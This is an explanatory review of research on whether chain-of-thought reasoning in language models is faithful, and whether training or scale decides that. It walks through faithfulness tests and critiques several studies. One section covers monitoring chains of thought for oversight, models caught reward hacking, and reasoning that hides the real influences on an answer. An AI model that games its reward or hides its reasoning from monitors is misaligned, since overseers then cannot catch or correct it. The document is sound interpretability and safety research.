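# Whether training objectives or model scale determine if a language model's step-by-step reasoning is genuine

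## What it means for written reasoning to be genuine, and how it is tested

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem with several parts, it will usually write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text its chain of thought, or the chain for short. Does the final answer depend on those steps, or would the model have given the same answer whatever it had written? Where models differ in this, does the difference come from what their training rewarded or from their size?

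Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers noticed models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt showed worked examples or merely told the model to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" that write long chains of reasoning without any such prompt. One from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Researchers disagree about what role the written text plays. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University likens it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words barely matter, while OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that the company's model is "reasoning like a human would".

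Nearly all current models are transformers, and their architecture gives us a reason to expect the written steps to matter at least some of the time. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so a result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the written chain. The length required depends on the model and the task, and many everyday questions need far fewer steps. A model can work out the answers to those questions internally and write a chain anyway.

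### Size, ability and the stages of training

Scale here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that training sets. The twelve reasoning models that Young compared in *Lie to Me* (2026) ran from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion. (Many of the largest use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion at a time, so even "size" can mean two things.)

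Scale is easily confused with capability, which is how well a model does a given task. Larger models tend to do better, but two models of about the same size can perform very differently. In Jia and Mu's tests for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 86.5% on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3%.

Training happens in stages, and each one optimises something different:

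| Stage | What the model trains on | What the training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of general text | Predicting the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example outputs, often with full chains | Reproducing the examples token by token |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses, one better than the other | Making the better response more likely relative to the worse one |
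| Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) | Questions with checkable answers | Getting the final answer right, whatever the chain contains |
| Distillation | Outputs of another, usually stronger, model | Reproducing those outputs, as in SFT |

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Distillation is a kind of SFT, but it has its own row because many small reasoning models learned to write chains that way.

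The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, a family of open models, in the usual order of pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists very unequal amounts of data for the 7-billion-parameter version: 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, about 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The institute also released variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so developers don't have to follow the usual order.

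Outcome RL is a loop with two parts, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes for Olmo 3. A generator has the model attempt questions, writing a reasoning chain and an answer for each. A trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is outcome RL in which a program can check the answers automatically, as with maths.

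Neither SFT nor outcome RL requires a model's answer to depend on its written steps. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, 5 of the pens are broken, and a model is asked how many work. It writes "3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31" and answers 31. SFT on this text trains the model to reproduce both the 36 and the 31, but doesn't require it to compute the 31 from the 36. Outcome RL scores only the answer, so a chain with 46 in place of 36 would earn full reward if it still ended on 31. According to Korbak and colleagues, the only pressure on the chain is to help the model reach a correct answer. Training should therefore strengthen steps that help, but it doesn't penalise the model for writing steps it doesn't use.

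In practice, other training pressures also affect the chain of thought. A developer may penalize long chains, or reward outputs for looking good, which can change the chain too because largely the same parameters produce both. Developers can also reward the steps directly, which is a different objective.

### Reliance, disclosure and coherence

Researchers usually call genuine reasoning "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used the word for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, as distinct from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They also argued that it is more useful to ask how faithful a model is on a given kind of task than to give a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation loses information about what it explains, so a determined critic will always find a case where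 the two diverge.

Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasoning process, so experimenters measure something observable in its place. They have measured different things but used the same name for them.

From here on, "genuine" mainly refers to reliance, the degree to which the final answer changes when someone changes the written steps. Steps are decorative if changing or removing them does not affect the answer.

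Disclosure concerns whether the chain mentions a factor that demonstrably changed the answer, such as a hint planted in the question.

Coherence depends only on the text. The chain and the answer must take the same position, and the text must explain any change of position. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) formally defines this as "stance consistency" and keeps it separate from causal influence.

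A chain can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31" and answers 31. The chain is coherent, but if the model also answers 31 when someone replaces the steps with a row of dots, its answer didn't depend on them. In another case, a tester changes 36 to 46, and the model continues with "46 − 5 = 41" but answers 43. The answer changed when the steps changed, so the model relied on them to some extent, but the answer contradicts the chain.

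Even on ordinary questions, a model's written reasoning can support its answer without disclosing what influenced it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No 198 times out of 200, reasoning that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, where the same reasoning gives Yes, it still answered No 126 times out of 200, this time arguing that "south of" means little between continents. In both cases the reasoning is consistent with the answer but doesn't mention whatever was pulling the model towards No.

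A decorative chain can still be accurate. A model might compute 36 and then 31 internally, and also write "36, then 31". Changing the text would not affect the internal computation, so the answer would not rely on the chain, even though the chain described what happened. Jia and Mu state that their test covers only the link from the chain to the answer and leaves open whether the chain reflects the internal computation. Every test of reliance has this limit, which is the best reason to use the word "reliance" for what these tests measure.

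### Cutting the chain short and deleting steps

All the tests change one thing, hold the rest fixed and look at what happens to the output. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer at every cut. If the answer was already settled after the first sentence, the later sentences did not change it. Lanham and colleagues called such reasoning post-hoc, because the model produced it after the conclusion was inevitable. The amount they found varied widely by task. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school-level science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

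In the pens example, suppose the tester cuts the chain after "3 × 12 = 36". A model that can subtract 5 without writing out the step will still answer 31, so the second step looks dispensable. The model may well answer 31 even if the tester removes the whole chain. The share of questions a model gets right without any chain is its no-chain accuracy. One way to measure it in a reasoning model, used in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, is to start the output with an empty thinking block so that the model goes directly to its answer.

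This shows that the model could answer without the chain, but not whether it used the chain when it had one. Many people who can do 3 × 12 − 5 in their heads will still read the 36 off the page if it is written there.

A finer test of the same kind deletes one step, keeps the others, and counts the deleted step as necessary if the answer changes. The share of necessary steps then serves as a score, for instance in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), and it can be very low. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tested four models on competition maths problems and had a judge model answer from each shortened chain. At every level of difficulty, the judge model gave the same answer after more than 90% of single deletions.

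The pens example shows that a model could score low even if it uses its written steps. Deleting "3 × 12 = 36" still leaves the 36 in the next step, "36 − 5 = 31". If the second step is deleted instead, the model can finish from the first. Neither step is necessary, yet the model could be using both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* generalizes this: if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, one deletion can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so the score should not exceed 1/*k* however genuine the reasoning. The problem is arguably worse, because if each of several routes is enough on its own, one deletion should never change the answer.

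### Inserting an error

Inserting an error gets around some of this, because the altered chain leads to a different answer. The tester might change 36 to 46, for example. The tester then normally cuts the chain just after the edit and lets the model write the rest, as Lanham and colleagues and Jia and Mu did. If the original ending were left in place, the chain would read "3 × 12 = 46, then 46 − 5 = 31", and a model that copied the last number would answer 31 even though it relied completely on the chain.

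If the model continues "46 − 5 = 41" and answers 41, that is good evidence that it relied on the written reasoning. Nothing in the question leads to 41, so the number almost certainly came through the edited step. Jia and Mu call this outcome error propagation.

An answer of 31 is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the chain and got 31 directly from the question. Or it may have read the 46, checked it against 3 × 12, recomputed, and continued from 36, in which case the chain mattered a good deal. A test that records only answers will count both cases as a lack of reliance.

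If the model writes "wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 46", it has plainly processed the edited step. Yee, Li and colleagues altered numbers in maths word problems in much this way in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They counted recoveries as faithful if the model announced them and unfaithful if it did not. Jia and Mu make the same distinction between "self-correction" and "silent bypass". But a model can also recompute internally without writing about it, so silence is weak evidence that it ignored the chain.

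Even classifying the written cases is difficult. When Jia and Mu gave their automatic judge four differently worded instructions, the share of recoveries it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators using fixed definitions, however, agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500 and never disagreed about whether the error had propagated. The propagation rate is therefore the reliable result from tests of this kind, while the split among the remaining cases depends a lot on who is judging.

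Experimenters have ways to narrow the ambiguity. One is to hide the question. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the corrupted chain was then all the model had to go on, and correct answers still appeared, especially from larger models. Those models cannot have been solving the problem afresh from the question. (This works only if the chain retains enough to repair. "3 × 12 = 46" still contains the 3 × 12, while "46 pens in all" would leave the model nothing to recover from.)

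Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4's recovery rate also depended on where the error appeared. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number also appeared earlier in the text, as it would if someone changed the 12 to 22 in the pens chain, and least often when the same wrong result appeared twice. A model that ignored its chain should recover about equally often in both cases, so at least some of GPT-4's recoveries depended on the text.

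Models might also notice the tampering and behave oddly because of it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models detect such edits with only very modest accuracy. This makes detection a less likely explanation for the results but doesn't rule it out.

Counting changed answers is a coarse measure, since an edit can shake a model's confidence without tipping it over. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, therefore track the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Write *a* for that answer, *x* for the question, *c* for the chain and *c′* for the edited chain. Their main measure is

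$$\Delta \log p = \log P(a \mid x; c) - \log P(a \mid x; c').$$

If the edit to 46 lowers the probability of 31 from 0.98 to 0.49, its log probability falls by log 2, or about 0.69, even if 31 remains the most likely answer. The measure uses this relative drop instead of plain subtraction because a model that starts out unsure has less probability to lose.

### Planting a hint

The hint test changes the question rather than the chain. The tester records the model's normal answer, then asks again with a hint toward a different one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 29". Other versions mark one option with a visual pattern or put the answer in the metadata. The tester counts only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because only those show that the hint had an effect, and then checks whether the chain mentions the hint.

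If the model switches to 29 and writes "3 × 12 = 34, then 34 − 5 = 29" without mentioning the professor, its reasoning fails on disclosure. The same chain can then be pasted under the original question, without the professor's hint. If the model answers 29 again, the hint affected the answer through the chain, so the model does rely on its written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this comparison systematically. With $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer and $c_h$ for the chain that the model wrote under the hint, the effect that travels through the chain is the average of

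$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

where the question *x* contains no hint in either term. For the professor hint it was distinguishable from zero in all three small models and on all three question sets they used, although the chains did not mention the hint. They conclude that an unmentioned hint may point to an incomplete account, and that on its own it doesn't prove the chain idle.

When a chain mentions the hint, whether that counts as disclosure depends on the scoring rule, so a disclosure rate means little without that rule. Suppose a chain reads, "The professor suggested 31; after working through the numbers, I also get 31." A keyword search would count this as disclosure. A judge model may decide that the mention is incidental and that the chain presents the answer as the model's own work. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared scoring methods that disagree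 in this way and found overall disclosure rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points, with a gap of 43.4 points on hints that appeal to someone's opinion.

### Why people who oversee models care

Developers and safety researchers read chains to catch misbehaviour. A monitor, as Korbak and colleagues use the term, is an automated system that reads a model's chain and flags suspicious cases, so that someone can block the response, replace it or look more closely. Monitoring has caught models exploiting a flaw in their reward, because they wrote things like "Let's hack" in the chain. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring might work. A model may need to write out its reasoning because the task is too long to do internally, or it may merely tend to. The first reason offers some assurance, since a plan that has to pass through the text leaves a trace there, provided people can still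 understand the text. The second offers less, because a tendency can disappear with the next round of training.

The three properties matter to an overseer in different ways. Disclosure helps when looking for a hidden influence, such as a user's opinion that swayed a medical answer. Coherence makes a chain easy to follow but, without the other two properties, also easy to trust too much. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation of a reoffending prediction for the real one. Reliance determines whether an overseer can catch errors by reading the chain. Jia and Mu point out that if the answer doesn't depend on the chain, mistakes in the text raise false alarms and a chain without mistakes may hide a shortcut. If the answer does depend on the chain, a monitor can catch a bad step, but it has to act before the model follows that step to the end.

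What determines a model's reliance on its written reasoning therefore matters in practice. Lanham and colleagues' early finding that larger models relied less on their chains on most tasks suggests that chains will become less informative as models grow, and that an overseer who wants a usable chain may have to use a smaller model. If the training objective determines reliance, developers can choose an objective and measure its effects. If reliance depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, a monitor would need to know that difficulty before judging how much reassurance a chain with no visible problems provides.

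## The case that model size decides

The case for size starts from the architecture. A larger transformer usually has more layers, which let it carry out more dependent steps before it has to write anything down, and wider layers, which let it hold more intermediate results at once. In the pens problem, a small model may have to write 36 before it can subtract 5, while a larger one can get to 31 internally. The larger model may still write both steps because it was trained to, but it would give the same answer without them. On this view, a reward cannot make a model need a written step that it can already do without, so models should rely less on written steps for any given task as they grow, whatever their training rewarded.

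A very small model that can't subtract 5 from 36 gains nothing from having 36 written in its reasoning steps, so its answer won't depend on those steps either. The scale view therefore predicts that, for each task, reliance on the steps starts low in the smallest models, peaks in models that can use the steps but can't solve the task without them, and then declines in larger models.

There is good evidence that models' internal ability is growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time without writing any steps. That length has doubled roughly once a year. For software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning, the doubling time is about half as long, because most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. So the scale view may be right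 about any fixed task, while the chain matters as much as ever on the harder tasks that people give to newer models. (Successive frontier models also differ in their training, so this trend isn't a pure effect of size.)

### The 2023 result

The empirical case began with tests on models that are now several generations old. Lanham and colleagues suspected that larger models would rely less on their chains of thought because they could more often predict the answer confidently without them. To compare sizes, they measured the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with its full chain as with no chain, with a high share indicating low reliance. The full test, which cut each chain after every sentence, would have taken too much computing to run at every size, and the simpler one ranked the tasks in much the same order.

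Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had built the models for an earlier Anthropic project, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. The eight models had 810 million, 1.6 billion, 3.5 billion, 6.4 billion, 13 billion, 22 billion, 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. After pretraining, the researchers trained all eight to be helpful conversational assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the same feedback data. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning rewards the language model for responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF is a kind of preference training. Like outcome RL, it uses reinforcement learning, but its reward reflects what people prefer and doesn't require a correct answer.

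On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On most tasks, this reliance on the chain fell steadily between those two sizes. On six tasks, the 13-billion model relied on its chain more than any other model in the series. Lanham and colleagues suspect that models smaller than 13 billion parameters couldn't yet use a chain, since writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all.

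The two tasks that peaked elsewhere were AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam. They were also the tasks on which the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, relied most on its chain, by some margin. AQuA fits the scale view well because the model still needed the chain, getting 28% right without it and 43% with it. LogiQA fits less well because the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

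Lanham and colleagues also gave the models addition problems, varying the difficulty by asking for the sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and models of any given size did so more often on the easier sums. This is probably the cleanest result in favour of the scale view, although it also shows that difficulty matters, since a model can be large enough to add two numbers without writing anything and still need its chain of thought to add sixteen.

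### Newer evidence on size

One of Lanham and colleagues' side results no longer holds for current models. In 2023, they found that replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggested that extra tokens alone didn't help a model compute. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition maths. Without a chain of thought, the model's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a string of counting numbers. Some recent models can evidently do useful work that never appears in the text, as we would expect on the scale view.

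Larger models also lose less accuracy when an error is planted in a reasoning chain. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) took the opening of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, made one equation wrong, and had thirteen models finish the solution. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model lost 58 percentage points of accuracy, its 8-billion model lost 29, and its 675-billion model lost 8. The other open models above 100 billion parameters lost between 3 and 6 points.

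This pattern supports the case less than it appears to. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, labelled the wrong figure a typo and recomputed it in writing, so it didn't ignore its chain. The thirteen models also came from seven developers, each of which trained its models differently. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found that reliance on the chain rises with size on a task that requires tracking a long series of swaps.

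### The objection that the measure is accuracy in disguise

Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes within a single series of unreleased models. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models with the same eight multiple-choice tasks. These models are old now too, but the resulting objection applies to any test that compares answers with and without a chain of thought.

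| Family | Sizes | Training after pretraining | Reliance as size grows, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 7 to 70 billion | RLHF | Falls on most tasks |
| FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 | 77 million to 20 billion | SFT on more than 1,800 language tasks | No clear trend within FLAN-T5; lower in the larger FLAN-UL2 |
| Pythia DPO | 70 million to 2.8 billion | Direct preference optimisation (DPO), preference training without a separate reward model | Rises up to 1 billion, then falls |

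The hump reappeared, but not at a fixed size. Reliance peaked at 13 billion parameters in Anthropic's series and at 1 billion in Pythia DPO, and in Llama 2 the decline seems to begin somewhere below 7 billion. AQuA was again an exception. As Llama 2 grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the share of matching answers on AQuA fell from 46% to 39%, so the largest model relied on its chain the most. (The FLAN-T5 figures need some caution. On one set of science questions, the appendix lists identical accuracies and match rates for the 77-million and 11.3-billion models, which looks like a copying error.)

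The left side of the Pythia hump turned out to be mostly an artefact. On AQuA, the 70-million-parameter model gave the same answer with and without a chain 99.6% of the time, which looks like almost no reliance on the chain. But it got only about 25% of the questions right, roughly what guessing would give. The explanation is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the version that Bentham and colleagues used, the correct option is always A, and the model scored 100% without a chain. When they shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%. It had been answering A regardless of the question, and adding a chain didn't change that.

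To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options in between, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided the original measure by that share:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{share of questions with the same answer with and without a chain}}{\text{share of questions with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

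A model that always answers A gives the same letter with or without a chain, and also after the options are shuffled, so both shares are close to 1, and so is the corrected score. A model that chooses by content picks the same letter only when the shuffle leaves its chosen option in place, about a quarter of the time with four options. If its answers with and without a chain match on 90% of questions, its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6. A higher score still means less reliance on the chain, so the tiny models no longer appear to rely on it least. With the correction, the hump in the Pythia DPO results became much shallower, while reliance in Llama 2 still fell with size.

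Accuracy accounted for almost none of the variation in the measure before the correction (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), but for most of it afterwards (R² = 0.74). The models that seemed to rely least on their chains were largely the ones that got the most questions right.

It's not hard to see why. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly without a chain and a share *q* correctly with one. Whenever it is right both times, its two answers are necessarily the same. The share of questions on which it is right both times can't be lower than *p* + *q* − 1, so

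$$\text{share of matching answers} \ge p + q - 1.$$

Lanham and colleagues' largest model scored 96% on the easier of their two sets of school science questions, both with and without a chain, so its answers had to match on at least 92% of those questions however it used its chain. On AQuA, the scores of 28% and 43% set no minimum, and the answers could have differed on every question. When a model without a favourite letter gets a question wrong at least once, its answers match less often, because it has several wrong options to choose from. A weak model with a favourite letter gives matching answers on these questions as well, which is how letter bias hid the relationship in the uncorrected figures.

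Part of the 0.74 probably comes from the correction itself. Larger models stick to the same letter less often, so the number Bentham and colleagues divide by shrinks as models improve, which raises the corrected score. But the relationship was even stronger, with an R² of 0.86, when they skipped the division and instead ordered the options differently for the two answers and counted matches by content. On the harder science questions, the measure was nearly the same as accuracy. The three Llama 2 models scored 54%, 65% and 77% with a chain, and their answers matched on 52%, 63% and 75% of questions.

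A defender of the scale view can accept all of this, since the view claims that a large model doesn't need the chain if it gets the question right either way. The objection applies to the further inference that the model didn't use the chain. Bentham and colleagues point out that if the match rate measured unfaithfulness, a highly capable model would count as unfaithful on every task it did well, however sensible its chains. Inserting errors into the chain would have been a better check on whether models use it, but Lanham and colleagues ran that test only on the 175-billion-parameter model in this study. Their evidence that the match rate agrees with the longer tests comes from comparing tasks, which doesn't guarantee that the measures also agree across model sizes.

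### Looking inside two sizes of the same model

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025) compared the internal workings of two Pythia base models instead of counting matching answers. The models had 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, with the same training objective and data.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that re-express this list as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. They ran each GSM8K problem through the model twice, once after three worked examples with written steps and once on its own. They then copied the values of some features from the first run into the second, a technique called feature patching, and let the model continue from there. If the correct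 answer becomes more likely, the copied features must have carried useful information.

In the 2.8-billion model, copying just two features raised the log probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 or more than 3.2, depending on the size of the autoencoder, which multiplies the probability by about 12 or 25. In the 70-million model, copying features mostly did harm, and in one setting the log probability fell by about 8 as the number of copied features grew. Including worked examples in the prompt also made the larger model's features easier to describe in words, but made no detectable difference in the small model.

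This fits the rising side of the hump, where a model has to reach a certain ability before written reasoning can help it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model relies on the steps it writes. The written steps belonged to other problems, and Chen and colleagues took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps of its own. They patched layer 2 in both models, which is a third of the way through the small model's 6 layers but a sixteenth of the way through the large one's 32. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. It is also possible that the patch transferred something general, such as a readiness to do maths, rather than a particular piece of reasoning.

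Comparing two model sizes also can't show where a turning point lies. Chen and colleagues called the result a "clear scale threshold" in their 2025 preprint, but in the version published in 2026 they changed this to a contrast between "these two scales", which is better supported.

### Size while training is held fixed

The Anthropic series gives the best evidence on size alone, because its models all had the same kind of training on the same feedback data. Size still affected how often a model could reach its usual answer without a chain of thought, which challenges the view that only the training objective matters. But the larger models were also better at the tasks, and Lanham and colleagues didn't compare models of equal ability and different sizes. The peak also shifts from 1 billion parameters in one family to 13 billion in another, which suggests that size matters mainly because it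 affects what a model can do.

These results also can't show how much training matters, because it was held fixed. The Anthropic series could have helped, since Ganguli and colleagues studied each size at eleven points between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF, but Lanham and colleagues compared only sizes. They suggested that the objective might matter because a base model learns to continue text plausibly, so it may follow its own written steps more closely than a model trained to produce responses that people rate highly. Inserted mistakes may then change the base model's answers more often. They left that question to future work.

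None of the models in the three main studies had been trained with outcome RL, which scores only the final answer. The Anthropic and Llama 2 models had RLHF, and the others had SFT, DPO or no further training. The chains that Lanham and colleagues collected from the 175-billion-parameter model averaged four sentences. Outcome RL could teach a model to rely on its written steps more than its size would suggest, or to reach the right answer regardless of what it has written, and the experiments on size don't support one possibility over the other.

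## The case that reinforcement learning makes reasoning genuine

A model that learns by imitation trains on reasoning that someone else wrote, while in outcome RL the model writes its own steps and is rewarded if its final answer is right. Suppose some of its attempts at the pens problem contain "3 × 12 = 36" and others "3 × 12 = 46". If its answer depends on that step, the attempts with 36 will reach the correct answer, 31, more often, so training will make the model more likely to write 36. Over many problems, it should learn to write steps that lead to right answers and to base its answers on those steps.

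The argument assumes that the answer already depends on the steps, because outcome RL doesn't reward a model for starting to rely on them.

### Sixteen models and one score

Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty make the most explicit case for RL in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They tested sixteen models on up to six tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, solving GSM8K maths problems, sorting news stories by topic, and answering multiple-choice questions on medicine, common sense and science. They conclude that RL on reasoning problems, rather than model size, separates models that use their steps from models that don't.

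The Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC) score combines two measurements. Necessity is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps from which the model produces the original answer when given only that step and the question.

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Multiplying necessity by one minus sufficiency gives a score that is near 1 when almost every step matters and almost no step is enough alone. A model called R1-32B scored 0.222 on film reviews, with a necessity of 39.8% and a sufficiency of 44.3%. On GSM8K it scored 0.861, with a necessity of 91.3% and a sufficiency of 5.7%.

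Basu and Chakraborty also compared each model's accuracy with and without a chain, and sorted the results into three modes. They call reasoning "genuine" if the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. They call it "scaffolding" if the chain raises accuracy that much but necessity is lower. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, with a gain of 94 points and a necessity of 1%. They call reasoning "decorative" if neither condition holds.

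Their main argument compares models from the same company:

| Model | Group in the study | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | SLRC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.017 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | RL-trained | 88.3% | 87.5% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 10.8% | 3.6% | 0.002 |
| R1-32B (DeepSeek) | RL-trained | 39.8% | 91.3% | 0.861 |
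| Grok-4 non-reasoning (xAI) | General-purpose | 7.2% | 6.5% | 0.039 |
| Grok-4 reasoning (xAI) | Thinking without RL | 1.4% | 15.7% | 0.027 |
| Average of six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters | Small models | 8% | 55% | 0.473 |

To rule out size, they point out that R1-32B scores far higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. But the scale view also predicts that the smaller model will score higher. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models, though o4-mini is presumably smaller. In both pairs, then, the higher-scoring model probably differs from the other in size as well as training.

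Their comparison at equal size is between MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, which both use 10 billion parameters on each token. Necessity on film reviews was 37% for MiniMax and 0% for Qwen. This does suggest that the number of active parameters doesn't fix reliance. It can't show that RL does, because Basu and Chakraborty put both models in the general-purpose group. (The models also differ in total size, at 230 billion and 122 billion parameters.)

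### Which models had reinforcement learning

The paper's methods section gives the full names of R1-32B and R1-70B as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Chua and Evans (2025) explain in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on 800,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1, without first training them by RL for reasoning. They learned to reason by imitating a model that had learned through RL. The two models' necessity scores of 91% and 93% on GSM8K therefore show that SFT can produce a model very sensitive to deletions, which is nearly the opposite of the first paper's conclusion.

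The other labels have problems too. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B with RL on reasoning problems, but the paper puts it in the general-purpose group, with a necessity of 11% on GSM8K. Google also used RL to train Gemini 2.5 Pro to think before answering, but the paper lists it as "not RL-trained". Basu and Chakraborty say they inferred the absence of RL in Grok-4's reasoning mode from the model's behaviour, which makes the argument circular. If xAI did use RL, Grok-4 is a counterexample, but they would have labelled it as not RL-trained because of its low scores.

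Only o4-mini is left in the RL-trained group, and its scores are strange. OpenAI doesn't show users its o-series models' reasoning chains. Basu and Chakraborty split each model's response into sentences, so for o4-mini they most likely deleted sentences from an explanation written after the hidden reasoning. They then gave it the review again with the shortened explanation, and it could reason again before answering.

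When one sentence was deleted from o4-mini's explanation of whether a film review was positive or negative, its answer changed 88% of the time. One of the reviews reads "very, very slow", which a capable model should call negative whichever sentence is missing. Given the review and only one sentence of its explanation, o4-mini repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. Either o4-mini almost always switched to the opposite answer, or many of its responses contained no readable answer and the scoring counted them as changes.

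The second explanation seems much more likely. Shuffling the sentences also changed 91% of o4-mini's answers on film reviews and 84% on maths, although the order of remarks about a film review should hardly matter. A limit on output length could have caused this if the hidden reasoning reached the limit before o4-mini wrote an answer.

Other models show similar signs. When told to answer directly, Kimi-K2.5 got 3% of film reviews right, and 0% with three differently worded prompts. Guessing would get about half of them right, so these scores don't support Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi can't judge a review without reasoning first. If Kimi's direct answers were often missing or unreadable, its 94-point gain on maths from the chain of thought is also doubtful, and so is the best example of scaffolding.

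Basu and Chakraborty caught one such error in their own program for reading answers about news topics. The program first gave Claude Opus an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After they corrected it, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. An error in reading answers can evidently make decorative reasoning score as genuine.

### What a low score can show

Low scores have a different problem, because both tests leave the question in the prompt. GPT-5.4 can read the review and answer correctly whatever happens to the steps, so its sufficiency of 98% on film reviews mostly reflects how easy the reviews are. Bentham and colleagues raised much the same objection to comparing answers with and without a chain.

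The small models' scores also seem to depend on how easy the task is. They average 8% necessity on film reviews, which even small models can often judge directly, and 55% on GSM8K, where they are more likely to need the steps. Their average SLRC on GSM8K is higher than that of any model in the general-purpose group, as the scale view predicts.

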